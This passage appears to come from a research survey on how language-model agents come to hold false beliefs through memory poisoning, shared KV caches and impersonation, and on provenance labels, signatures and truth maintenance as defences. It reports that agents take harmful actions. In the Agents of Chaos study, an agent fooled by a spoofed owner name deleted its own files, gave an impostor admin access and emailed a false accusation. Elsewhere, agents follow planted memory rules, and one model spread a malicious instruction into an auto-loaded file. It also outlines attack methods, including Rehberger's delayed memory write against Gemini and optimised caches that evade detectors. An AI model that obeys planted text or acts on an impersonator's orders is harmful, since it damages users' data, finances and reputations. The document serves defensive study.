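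In tests with GPT-5.6-Luna on tasks from a single domain, four of the five systems stored at least part of the attacker's text in about 98% of runs or more. Mem0, which extracts short facts from each session, did so in 61%. The systems differed much more in retrieval. A-MEM, which saves sessions as linked notes, returned the text in 90% of later sessions, while Graphiti returned it in 33%. Graphiti stores the full record of a session, but its search returns only the relations it has extracted between people, things and events. In one banking run, it saved the attacker's text word for word but left it out of the search results.

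Even when the agents retrieved the text, they did what the attacker wanted in at most a quarter of sessions. Over all later sessions, the rate ranged from 8% to 21%, depending on the memory system. Yang and colleagues then had a second language model rework the attacker's text for each system, using feedback from practice runs. This raised the rate to 44% for A-MEM and 46% for Letta. A-MEM stored and retrieved the reworked text about as often as the original, so the new wording must have worked there mainly by making the agent more likely to comply.

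The planted text also multiplied. An agent that obeys it may save a record of doing so, and later sessions may retrieve that record too. In A-MEM, about 40% of the sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one entry created or altered after the original write, and the reworked text raised this to 63%. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make the instruction look like an established requirement. The extra entries also make the instruction harder to remove, because they remain after the original is deleted, just as B's conclusion about [3,2] in the wumpus world remains after the lie about [2,3] is deleted.

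Starting the agents with dozens of ordinary conversations in memory gave some protection, because each search then had more entries to choose from besides the attacker's text. Letta's retrieval rate for that text fell from 56% to 8%, and its agents never acted on it. With Memora, the agents acted on the text in only 5% of later sessions, but 45% of runs included at least one such session, which matters more when the attacker needs only one payment.

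The systems tested in MemoryDojo nearly always stored the attacker's text, while OpenClaw, tested in the other benchmark, rarely stored a false fact. This may be because MemoryDojo's systems write to memory after every session, without an agent deciding what is worth keeping, and because Yang and colleagues count a surviving fragment as stored. MemoryDojo also plants instructions, so it can't show how often an agent would act on a plain false fact.

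The results agree on other points. Both show that storage poorly predicts what the agent later does, and that the design of the memory can greatly change the outcome even with the same model. Both also show that loading memories automatically is dangerous. Letta always keeps a core section of its memory in context, much as HERMES does with its saved memory. In the mixed series, Letta's agents were still acting on the text in about 15% of sessions more than 30 sessions after the attack, when the rates for the other four systems had already fallen.

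### Coding agents and their memory files

Agents that write software often keep their memory in plain text files, which the user can also edit. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested two of these agents, Claude Code and Codex, with two models each. In early trials, they found it hard to make the agents overwrite their memory files by showing them outside content. They therefore assumed that the attacker's text was already in the files, as could happen if the user copied a configuration from a public website.

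Once the text was there, agents often followed it, but this depended on how harmful it looked. One planted rule told the agent to add code that would print the user's private security key. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never complied in ten trials. Another entry claimed that the project's tests needed a particular old version of a software library and told the agent to install it. That version had known security flaws, but Opus installed it in nine trials out of ten and GPT-5.5 in eight. The two texts were in different files, which may account for part of the difference. Still, the second looks like a note any programmer might leave, and it relies on a false claim about the project.

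Planted text sometimes stayed in an agent's files even when the model recognised the attack or didn't act on it. When Opus found a planted rule to promote a brand of credit card, it ignored the rule and told the user. But it usually left the rule in the file, where a less careful model might read it next. When the entry about the old library was the only planted text, GPT-5.2 didn't install the library in any trial, but it moved the instruction to install it into the file that Codex loads automatically at the start of every session.

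Planted text doesn't always change what an agent does. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) tested files that either presented removing defensive checks as good engineering or just demanded it. Across 36 programming tasks with the agents Claude Code and OpenCode, the share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. General advice like this may leave more room for a model's usual behavior than a specific version number does.

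### Cases in real products

Most of the known cases involving commercial products are demonstrations by security researchers. Johann Rehberger's post on his blog Embrace The Red, *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, describes how he planted false facts in the memory of his own account with Google's Gemini assistant. Gemini generally doesn't use its memory tool while it is processing untrusted material, so Rehberger arranged for the write to happen later. He asked Gemini to summarise a document about Einstein that contained hidden instructions. These made Gemini end its summary with an offer to say more and a note to save certain details if the user answered "yes", "sure" or "no". When Rehberger replied, Gemini treated the note as his request and recorded that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

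Rehberger published the attack in February 2025, two months after reporting it to Google. Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low. The attack requires the user to continue the conversation, and Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory. But the same method, a command that takes effect when the user replies, worked best against OpenClaw's memory in the later benchmark.

In October 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a proof of concept against the memory of Amazon Bedrock Agents. Dash and colleagues list both cases among "real-world incidents", although neither had a real victim. Gadgil and colleagues describe another demonstration, in which Cisco used a malicious software package to alter Claude Code's memory files. The change survived restarts and affected every project on the machine until Anthropic blocked this method.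 Gadgil and colleagues also cite Snyk, a security company that documented a campaign by actual attackers in which malicious skills on the public registry ClawHub poisoned agents' memory files.

The widest known use of the technique is commercial. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant promotional entries in users' memories. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, telling it to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included long passages of marketing copy for the company's product. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and free tools for making the buttons were available online.

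These prompts reach the assistant as if the user had typed them, so the companies were in effect impersonating users, which Dash and colleagues assume their attacker can't do. Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entries or whether anyone received worse advice. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

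Such an entry, if an assistant saves it, is similar to the false rule about breezy squares, because a belief about which source to trust can affect many later answers. Microsoft notes that some of the websites also have comment sections and forums. An assistant that has learned to trust a whole site may also trust what strangers write there.

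## What changes when agents pass internal states instead of words?

A false entry in an agent's memory file is a sentence that anyone who opens the file can read. Agents that exchange internal states leave no such text. They commonly exchange the KV cache, which a language model builds up as it processes text.

### How one agent continues from another's cache

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To choose the next token, the model compares a further list, the query $q$, with the keys of all the tokens so far. The better a token's key matches, the more of its value the model takes in:

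$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$, and $d$ is the length of a key. Raschka's *coding the kv cache in llms* gives the example of a model that has processed "Time flies" and is about to produce "fast". The keys and values of the first two words don't change, so the program stores them instead of computing them again, and these stored numbers are called the KV cache. Once the model has the cache, it no longer needs the earlier text.

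A second agent doesn't need the text either. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe LatentMAS, in which agents such as a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver all run on the same model. Only the last agent writes anything. The others feed their hidden states back into the model where words would normally go, and then hand over their caches. In every layer, the program puts agent A's keys and values in front of agent B's:

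$$K_B \leftarrow [K_A;\, K_B], \qquad V_B \leftarrow [V_A;\, V_B]$$

The sums in the first formula now run over A's tokens as well as B's, and the formula has no term for who computed a key. B carries on as if it had processed A's text itself, as Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, explains. Current systems come no closer than this to performing TELL on another agent's knowledge base. A text message has to pass through the receiver's own encoding before it can influence anything, whereas a borrowed cache skips that step, as *Close Enough is Nowhere Near* (2026) points out. (The sender takes a risk too, because an outsider who sees a cache may be able to reconstruct private inputs from it, according to Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*.)

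### What the receiver gains, and what it believes

Passing caches saves the sender the work of writing a message and the receiver the work of processing it. Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS ran about four times as fast as agents that exchanged text, produced 71% to 84% fewer output tokens, and was up to 14.6% more accurate than the systems they compared it with. In *Think Before You Speak*, Khare (2026) blended the caches of models of different sizes. The receiving model began its answer up to 12.2 times sooner than with text, and scored up to 8.6 percentage points higher than it did alone. But caches are large, and Liu notes that on a slow network, or with a short prompt, moving one can take longer than the work it avoids.

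The accuracy gains are harder to interpret. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested LatentMAS by giving the receiver a cache from a different question. This made almost no difference to accuracy on school mathematics, science and medical questions, which the receiver could answer alone. With one model, accuracy on the mathematics questions was 93.68% with either cache. The receiver was evidently not relying on what the sender had worked out about the question. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), a separate audit, also concludes that overall accuracy doesn't show what a message contributed.

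The result was very different when only the sender had the facts. Cheng and colleagues invented sets of four statements linking made-up names to made-up words, showed them to the sender, and asked the receiver which name went with a given word. With the right cache, the receiver answered every question correctly. With a cache of irrelevant statements, it did no better than guessing among the four names. When it got another example's cache, about 64% of its answers matched that example's answer, and only 11% were correct. So the receiver does take facts from a cache, including misleading ones, and it depends on them most when it has no evidence of its own. Cheng and colleagues also tested two other systems. One showed about a tenth of the effect, and the other showed no detectable effect.

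Agents in deployed multi-agent systems still exchange text, according to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026). But the servers that run language models already move caches between machines to save computation. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) describes how, even without an attacker, such a system can wrongly reuse a cache that a different version of the model computed, because it checks only that the text matches.

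### A plausible statement with a corrupted state behind it

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studies what happens when one of the agents sharing caches is malicious. The experiments used 65 problems from HiddenBench, a test in which a group has to pool its clues. Each private clue went to exactly one of several specialist agents, and no specialist had all of them. A planner first noted what evidence the problem needed. Each specialist then sent a coordinator a short visible statement and its full KV cache, and the coordinator gave the answer. All the agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

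Without an attacker, the coordinator's answer exactly matched the correct one in 33.8% of problems (22 of 65) when it used the caches and 23.1% (15 of 65) when it had only the visible statements. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14), although a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers shows a slightly clearer advantage for the caches. The evidence is much stronger on HotPotQA, a set of 7,405 questions that require combining facts, where the caches raised the exact-match rate from 24.4% to 45.0%. Brito and Baquero estimate that the caches would also cut the time per HiddenBench problem from 3.0 to 2.4 seconds if the specialists worked in parallel. The caches took up about 279 megabytes per problem.

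The caches had an advantage in this comparison because a cache covers everything in the specialist's context, including its clues, while the text coordinator received only a brief statement. A single model that read all the clues as text solved 18 of the 65 problems, which is too close to 22 to show whether the caches helped by carrying more information or by carrying it in a better form.

Brito and Baquero then put one specialist per problem under an attacker's control. In a repeat run without an attack, the coordinator got 21 problems right. They tried several attacks:

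| What the malicious specialist sent | Exact match (no attack: 0.323) |
|---|---|
| A cache produced while arguing for a chosen wrong answer | 0.231 |
| A cache partly replaced with random numbers | 0.000 |
| A cache with some numbers multiplied by eight | 0.000 |
| A cache optimised to mislead while its numbers stayed a normal size | 0.077 |

The first attack comes closest to planting a false fact. The coordinator gave the attacker's chosen answer in 27 of the 65 problems and got wrong nine of the 21 it had previously solved, but the overall fall in accuracy could be due to chance. The other attacks make the coordinator fail without leading it to any particular belief.

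Crude versions of this attack are easy to catch. Brito and Baquero compared the size of the numbers in each specialist's cache with those of its peers. This check rejected every cache with random or enlarged numbers and no honest ones, but it also accepted every optimised cache, and these cut the coordinator's score from 21 problems to five. On 100 HotPotQA questions, optimised caches reduced exact matches from 47% to 16%, and the check again rejected none of them. A detector trained to recognise malicious caches also caught none of the 65 once the attacker took the detector into account.

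To run the optimised attack, an attacker needs the coordinator's model and has to tailor the cache to each problem. In these tests, the attacker also used the correct answer. Caches tailored to one problem did much less damage when Brito and Baquero reused them on another, and a single alteration meant to work on every problem did no damage.

### Why reading the visible statement can't help

When agents communicate in text, an inspector reads the same sentence as the receiver. Here, the inspector reads the specialist's statement, but the coordinator answers from the specialist's cache, which need not match the statement. A specialist can send an unobjectionable statement about its clues with a cache unrelated to those clues.

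Brito and Baquero added a verifier that judged the statements and removed suspicious specialists along with their caches. When caches contained random numbers, the coordinator still matched only 15.4% of answers. Even when the malicious specialist argued openly for a wrong answer, the verifier caught it in only 33 of 65 problems and threw out 89 of 188 honest contributions. Accuracy was lower than with no verifier.

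An inspector could instead check whether the cache agrees with the statement. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) tests this with pairs of caches that differ in one private fact. Changing that fact shifted the probability of the receiver's target answer by 13.8 percentage points. Checks based on the text alone, or on the size of the numbers in the cache, barely beat chance at telling the caches apart. A method that works out which answer the public statement implies, and then looks for that answer in the cache, did tell them apart. However, the examples were artificial, and the method would find no mismatch if an agent lied consistently in both its statement and its cache.

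### A keyed code for the cache

Brito and Baquero's own remedy doesn't try to interpret the cache. The specialist and the coordinator share a secret key, which the specialist uses to compute a short code from a description of what it is sending. The description covers:

- the identities of the specialist and the model
- the problem and session
- a fingerprint of the visible statement
- the dimensions and format of the cache
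- a fingerprint of the cache's contents

The coordinator recomputes the code from what it receives. If anything has changed, the codes won't match, and an attacker without the key can't produce one that does. Including the session in the code stops an attacker from reusing an old cache, and including the statement stops them from pairing an honest statement with a different cache.

The check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. These trials used records of earlier runs, which didn't include the complete caches, but in separate tests the check also caught a change to a single number. After a rejection, the coordinator can ignore the specialist altogether or fall back on its visible statement. On HiddenBench, the coordinator got 22 answers right when it ignored the specialist and 12 when it used the statement. On HotPotQA, the two policies did about equally well.

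A matching code proves that the cache arrived as the specialist sent it. In the wumpus world, it would expose an intermediary who removed the "not" from Dog's report, or an impostor who didn't have Dog's key. But Dog could lie and attach a valid code. In the attack that left the coordinator with five correct answers, the specialist produced the bad cache itself. It would have the key, so its cache would pass the check.

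### A mark inside the cache

Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, put the proof of origin into the cache itself. In each layer, the sender picks 16 of the 128 numbers in every key and value, and adds or subtracts a small amount $\alpha$. A secret key determines which numbers it picks and the pattern of signs $\sigma$, each of which is +1 or −1. A number $x$ becomes $x + \alpha\sigma$. A verifier with the key multiplies by the same sign:

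$$(x + \alpha\sigma)\,\sigma = x\sigma + \alpha$$

Averaged over many numbers, the $x\sigma$ terms roughly cancel and $\alpha$ remains. Someone without the key sees only slightly altered numbers.

In a chain of four agents, the verifier detected the mark in all 1,500 transfers. It scores the mark's strength and accepts any cache that scores above 0.01. Genuine caches scored at least 0.291, and checks with the wrong key scored at most 0.007. With the mark added, the agents' accuracy rose slightly on three benchmarks and fell from 71% to 69% on a medical one, but these changes were all within the range of chance. When the key was also tied to the question, only one of 500 reused caches passed.

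Beheshti and Xu describe the mark as fragile, meaning that any change large enough to affect the agents' reasoning should also disrupt it. Their results contradict this. One attack reduced accuracy from 92.4% to 1.4%, but the altered caches still scored 0.302 on average, against 0.307 for untouched ones. They count this as a success because the verifier still detects the mark. But under their rule, a score above 0.01 means that the transfer is authentic, so the verifier would accept the altered caches. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, since genuine scores vary by more than the 0.005 difference. Scores for individual layers revealed which layers another attack had changed, but only when Beheshti and Xu compared the altered caches with the originals, which a receiver wouldn't have. The keyed code is better for detecting changes in transit.

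The mark can also expose a dishonest insider that replaces the content it received, which Brito and Baquero's code can't do. Each agent in the chain adds to the cache without changing the earlier part, so the planner's mark should still be there at the end. In normal runs, the verifier found it 500 times out of 500. When the critic discarded what it had received and substituted its own content, the verifier found the planner's mark only three times, even though the critic's own mark was valid. But an agent that keeps its input, adds a falsehood and marks it with its own key still passes, as Beheshti and Xu acknowledge. The method also requires agents with the same architecture, and it raises false alarms if the system compresses the cache or drops tokens from it.

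### When another model does the reading

A cache can also weaken the receiver's defences when nobody has tampered with it. If the sender and receiver are different models, a program called a mapper must translate the sender's cache into a form the receiver can use. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that receivers can then lose much of the protection they would have if they read the same content themselves. For example, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in web pages learned to do so from its own encoding of such pages. If a cheaper model reads the page and passes on its cache, the trained model never encodes the page. The paper tested harmful requests and planted instructions, not false facts, but a developer who has a less careful model do the reading can't rely on a more careful receiver to catch what the first model missed.

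## What does recording the source of each statement achieve?

In the wumpus world, B couldn't tell the third party's lie about [2,3] from its own observations, because it stored statements without their sources. The obvious fix is for B to store "the third party says there is no pit in [2,3]" instead of "there is no pit in [2,3]". The longer sentence is true even if the third party is lying, so B can store it without harm. B then needs a rule for when it may infer the shorter sentence from the longer one.

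### The logic of "says"

Abadi, Burrows and colleagues worked out such a rule in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (1993). They had computer networks in mind, where a server must decide whose requests to carry out. They write "A says s" when a speaker A makes a statement s. This alone proves nothing about s. The receiver can conclude s only if it also accepts that A controls s, which they define as follows:

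$$A \text{ controls } s \quad \text{means} \quad (A \text{ says } s) \rightarrow s$$

B's store now contains "T says $\neg Pit_{2,3}$", where T is the third party. B has no reason to accept T as an authority on pits, so it can't derive $\neg Pit_{2,3}$, and the lie changes none of B's beliefs about pits.

Recording the source of each statement also limits the effect of contradictions. B can believe both that there is a breeze in [2,2] and that T says there isn't, because those two beliefs are consistent. In the logic, speakers count as saying whatever follows from their statements, so if T contradicts itself, it counts as saying every statement. But B's own beliefs don't change unless B accepts T as an authority on something.

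In the Edinburgh model, every speaker is in effect an authority on everything. B can be more selective, because "controls" links a particular speaker to a particular statement. B might accept Dog's word on which squares are safe but not on whom to obey. B can also require two speakers to make the same statement before accepting it, which Abadi and colleagues compare to a joint signature.

The rule suits requests better than facts. If Alice owns a file and asks the server to delete it, her request makes it right to delete the file. But saying that a square is safe doesn't make it safe. If B accepts that Dog controls $\neg Pit_{2,3}$, it assumes that Dog would say this only if it were true, which requires Dog to be honest and to have working sensors. The logic makes B's assumption explicit but doesn't help B decide whether to make it.

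### Source labels in Jason

Jason, an interpreter for the agent programming language AgentSpeak, attaches a source to every belief. If agent b tells agent a that v(10) is true, a stores `v(10)[source(b)]`. According to its documentation, Jason labels beliefs from an agent's own senses `source(percept)` and the agent's notes to itself `source(self)`.

*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) gives exact rules for these labels. A belief can have several sources. If a sender retracts a statement with an "untell" message, the receiver removes that sender from the belief's sources and deletes the belief only if no source remains. With such labels, B could see that the report of a breeze in [2,2] came from its own senses and the denial came from T.

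A Jason label gives weaker protection than "says", though. In the logic, B can't use T's statement until it accepts T as an authority. In Jason, the statement becomes a belief as soon as it arrives, unless an acceptance test discards the message. A query that names no source matches a belief from any source, so an agent will trust every sender if its programmer forgets to specify sources.

In an example from Vieira and colleagues, a robot in a helicopter watches a fire and reports to a commander on the ground. When the commander comes to believe that the fire is spreading in some direction, its plan is to send the nearest firefighting robot there. The plan names no source so that it works for both reports and the commander's own observations. A false report from anyone whose messages the commander accepts would therefore also trigger it. The programmer could prevent this by restricting the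 plan to reports from the helicopter.

The labels can also fail to show where a belief came from. When an agent's plan adds a belief, Jason labels it `source(self)`. If B had a plan that reacted to T's lie by recording a pit in [3,2], the new belief would be labelled as B's own. The formal rules also don't record chains of speakers, so if one agent repeats what another told it, the label names only the agent that repeated it. Even a correct label only identifies the speaker. In Williams's lecture slides *Communication in Jason*, the slide after a step-by-step table of "tell" and "untell" reads "Still doesn't protect you from liars".

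### Which attackers a signature stops

A source label is useful only if the receiver knows who sent the message, which a digital signature can establish. The sender computes the signature from the message and a private key, which it keeps secret. The receiver uses the sender's public key, which anyone may have, to check that the signature fits the message.

Suppose Crane receives a signed message that the square to its north, [1,2], is safe. Crane also has a certificate from S, a certification authority, which vouches for other parties' keys. In the logic of Abadi and colleagues, keys count as speakers too, and Crane reasons as follows:

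1. Key K says that [1,2] is safe (the signature fits).
2. S says that K is Dog's key (from the certificate).
3. K is Dog's key (from 2, because Crane accepts S as an authority on keys).
4. Dog says that [1,2] is safe (from 1 and 3).

The signature lets Crane reason only as far as line 4. To conclude that the square is safe, Crane must also accept Dog as an authority on safe squares. Even line 3 requires Crane to accept the certification authority's word.

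Like the keyed code for KV caches, a signature stops an impostor or an intermediary who alters Dog's report, but it does not stop Dog itself from lying. If Dog does lie, the signature gives Crane good evidence of who lied.

An intermediary can still do some harm without changing a message, by holding it back or by recording it and sending it again when it is no longer true. Dog's signed report that the gold is in [1,1] remains correctly signed after Crane moves the gold. Abadi and colleagues leave such replays out of their logic, and practical systems add a time or serial number to what the sender signs.

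Intermediaries that summarise are harder to deal with, because a summary changes the words and the original signature no longer matches. The summariser can only sign its own version. Abadi and colleagues call this "quoting": Crane learns that the summariser says that Dog says the square is safe. Crane can conclude that Dog said so only if it trusts the summariser about what Dog said.

### When a name stands in for a key

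*Agents of Chaos* describes an attempt to impersonate the owner of an agent that recognised its owner by name. Twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher changed their display name to "Chris" and made requests that only the owner should make. In a channel where Ash and the impersonator had already talked, Ash noticed that the user ID, which stays the same when a display name changes, wasn't Chris's, and refused.

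The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation. This time Ash accepted the display name. It deleted its memory and configuration files, changed its own name, and gave the impostor administrative access. The team suggests putting the owner's user ID in the agent's permanent instructions, so the agent can check it in every channel. This would work on Discord, but other services may not offer an ID that stays the same.

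In a later test, a researcher used the same trick to plant a false fact. Posing as Chris, she told Ash that a certain person was threatening him and asked it to warn everyone. Ash emailed the false accusation to its contacts, and several of them soon wrote to the researcher about it. Checking the sender's identity would not have exposed the impostor, because the emails came from Ash's real account.

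Authentication also fails if an attacker takes over a genuine account or steals a key. Two other agents received an email from someone who claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said an impostor now controlled Andy's accounts. The agents messaged Andy's Discord account, received a reply that it was still him, and rejected the claim. They were right, but an impostor controlling the account would have given the same answer.

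Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 for agents from different developers, uses ordinary web security for authentication. Under its 2025 specification, an agent publishes a card that lists the login methods it accepts, and other agents send their credentials alongside their messages, not inside them. The receiving program can therefore identify who is connected to it. But if it saves a claim from a message to memory, it also has to record who sent it, because the text of the claim doesn't prove where it came from.

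### Who may say what about whom

A language model may treat a claim as fact even when it knows who made it. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) asked agents to choose between two software packages. In one case, the description of a package called poolwarden claimed that its competitor, connreef, was no longer actively developed and that poolwarden had replaced it. Both claims were false, and the registry's data showed that connreef had the more recent release and many more downloads. The publisher had posted the claims under its own name, in its own entry, so there was no impostor or intermediary to detect.

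In 72 tests of this kind, an agent running Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's package every time. When Louck and colleagues rewrote each description as a quotation from its publisher, the agent still chose the attacker's package every time. It mentioned that the publisher "states" something and then reasoned as if it were true. Adding a warning that nobody had checked statements about other packages reduced the attacker's successes to 51. In a separate test where the entry had a valid signature, the attack succeeded 69 times out of 72, and in half the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

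Louck and colleagues propose that the system check whether a speaker is entitled to make a claim, an entitlement they call standing. A publisher has standing to describe its own package. It may make a claim about another package only if the registry has designated it as an authority on that kind of claim. For example, the registry might designate a security team to report vulnerabilities. The check requires knowing who is speaking and what the claim is about, but not whether the claim is true. A language model finds claims about competitors, and the program deletes the offending sentences before the agent chooses a package.

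In testing, the defence stopped all but one of 131 attacks that had succeeded without it, and it changed none of 348 choices between ordinary packages. It flagged 0.9% of ordinary pairs of entries. On thirteen further models, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, and about a tenth of these attacks still succeeded after the sentence was deleted. Some of those remaining successes weren't due to the claim, because the models sometimes chose the attacker's package even when its whole description was gone.

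An attacker can also try to word its claim so that the check misses it. Louck and colleagues had a language model write such claims using knowledge of how the check worked. Nearly all of them passed the check, but they were so vague that they changed only 1.7% of the agent's decisions.

Standing doesn't protect against lies that a publisher tells about its own package. It can also suppress true warnings about other people's packages if the registry hasn't named the right authorities. It works best where every subject has an owner, as in a catalogue. In the wumpus world, nobody owns square [2,3], so the designer would have to decide which agents may report on it, and would surely include Dog.

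### Taking a lie back out

Source labels become more useful once B learns that T lied, because B can then find and delete everything T told it. To find the false conclusion it drew itself about [3,2], B also needs a record of what each belief depends on.

Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that keeps such a record. It stores one or more reasons for each belief. A reason lists other beliefs that must be present, and sometimes beliefs that must be absent. If a belief loses its last valid reason, the program marks it "out" instead of deleting it, then checks every belief that depended on it. An "out" belief can come back if one of its reasons becomes valid again.

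Suppose B follows the rule that it should avoid a square if there may be a pit in it and B doesn't believe that it is clear. Its beliefs then change as follows:

| Belief | What it rests on | While B believes T | After B withdraws T's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a breeze in [2,2] | B's senses | in | in |
| There is a pit in [2,3], [3,2] or both | The breeze, the formula and the two safe squares | in | in |
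| There is no pit in [2,3] | T's statement | in | out |
| There is a pit in [3,2] | The pit is in [2,3] or [3,2], and not in [2,3] | in | out |
| B should avoid [2,3] | There may be a pit there, and B doesn't believe the square is clear | out | in |

B loses both falsehoods and keeps its observation. B also becomes cautious about [2,3] again, because it no longer holds the belief that had removed its caution. If B had looked into [2,3] and found no pit, it would have kept "there is no pit in [2,3]", because it would have had a second reason to believe it.

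Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) instead describes a program that labels each belief with the sets of assumptions from which it follows. The belief that there is a pit in [3,2] would have a set containing T's word and B's own senses. B can find out what it would believe without T just by ignoring every set that includes T's word. If T denies the breeze in [2,2], the program records that T's word on this point and B's senses can't both be right, and it draws no conclusions from the two together, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

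Both methods assume that the recorded reasons are complete, which may not hold when agents repeat what they were told. Suppose B tells Crane about the pit in [3,2], and Crane later tells B the same thing. If B records Crane as a second source, B will keep the belief after withdrawing T's statement, even though that statement was its only basis. B also needs to tell Crane that it no longer believes in the pit, which requires a record of whom it told. B can send this correction with Jason's "untell", but that won't undo what Crane did in the meantime.

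### How language-model agents lose the source

A logic-based agent can record its reasons because each inference has definite premises, but a language model's summary has no such premises to record because the model draws on its whole context at once. If an agent merges an email, a web page and the user's instructions into a single memory, deleting that memory to remove what came from the web page would also delete the user's instructions.

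Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways in which this can hide an untrusted source, even if the program labelled the original text correctly:

- The agent rewrites the text in its own words, and the result looks like its own note.
- A trusted tool returns text that an attacker controls, and the agent credits the tool.
- The attacker plants the same claim in several places, and the agent takes the copies for independent support.

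Louck's remedy, called TMA-NM, labels each item when it enters memory, based on the channel it came through and never on its content. Anything derived from an item inherits its label, so a summary of an untrusted web page is also untrusted. A tool's output is untrusted if any of its inputs were. The agent can't use an untrusted value in an action with consequences, such as a payment, until two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that specific action.

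Louck tested this with eight models. Attacks that disguised their source succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences but never against TMA-NM. An exhaustive check of a small formal model of the system also found no way around the rule. But the guarantee covers only actions with consequences, so an untrusted item can still influence what the agent tells the user.

The guarantee also depends on correct labels for the channels. The label "code graph" would have been accurate for the false entries that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues planted, but also for the genuine ones. A useful label would have to name the person who wrote each entry.

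### Showing labels and enforcing them

A program can show source labels to the model and leave the decision to it, or it can enforce them itself. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, compared the two in a simulated office assistant that looked after payments, billing contacts and reports for 60 sessions. For each of six models, the test planted 150 false values or instructions in documents that the assistant read. The table gives the percentage that later caused a wrong action:

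| Model | No labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

With enforcement, the program asked the user to confirm any untrusted value before the assistant acted on it. A few attacks still succeeded with Llama because the simulated user approved one bad request in ten. Without enforcement, the result depended on the model. When both a trusted and an untrusted entry were available, models that used one of them always chose the trusted one. The failures occurred when there was no trusted entry, and in those cases Llama used the untrusted value almost every time.

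Labels worked much better in Motwani's tests than publishers' names did in the package tests. This may be partly because Motwani's labels described an entry as untrusted, whereas a publisher's name leaves the model to judge whether to trust the publisher. Motwani's assistant could also ask the user instead of acting, while the agents in the package tests had to choose between two entries, both written by interested parties. Motwani's planted texts were also simple and were not designed to get around the labels.

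At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had contained a planted item. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the planted items that the assistant had saved were still in memory, because its notes didn't record which document they came from. With labels, none remained. But the labels covered whole sessions, so the program would also have deleted legitimate facts that the assistant noted after reading a planted document in the same session. Motwani didn't measure this loss, but cites another benchmark, MemSecBench, which found that repairs often remove harmless memories too.

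Deleting only the original item would avoid some of this loss but leave in place whatever agents had derived from it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which agents derived new skills from harmful ones over several rounds. Removing the original harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all.

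Enforcing labels reduces what the assistant can do without the user, even when there is no attack. A real supplier may send a new account number by email, and the program can't distinguish it from a planted one. In Motwani's test, the share of requests that the assistant completed correctly without involving the user fell from between 89% and 100% to 86% for every model. Each legitimate fact from outside required one exchange with the user, after which the program stored it as the user's own statement. Louck reports no loss of usefulness from TMA-NM, but Motwani notes that TMA-NM also asks for a one-time confirmation in such cases. The two may differ mainly in whether they count asking the user as a loss of usefulness.

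Showing labels without enforcing them was more disruptive for the careful models, which completed only 70% to 75% of requests without asking the user. The program sometimes merged the user's answer with an older, untrusted entry on the same subject and labelled the result untrusted, so the assistant later asked the question again. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries separate prevented this.

Agents that share memories need to share the source labels too. *Forget to Improve* (2026) reports that scoring each memory partly by its source before passing it on reduced the share of poisoned entries that agents forwarded from 73% to 3%. This test used a simulated group of agents running on small models. In a separate test on a single agent's memory, the same kind of score stopped every attack as long as the sources were genuine, but attacks succeeded up to 30% of the time when attackers made their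 entries look like the agent's own conclusions.

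## When should an agent believe what it is told?

A source label identifies who made a statement, and a signature can show that the label is right, but agent B still has to decide whether to believe the statement. In the best-known theory of how beliefs should change, an agent believes whatever it is told. Much of the later work is about sensible ways to let the agent refuse.

### A rule that accepts everything

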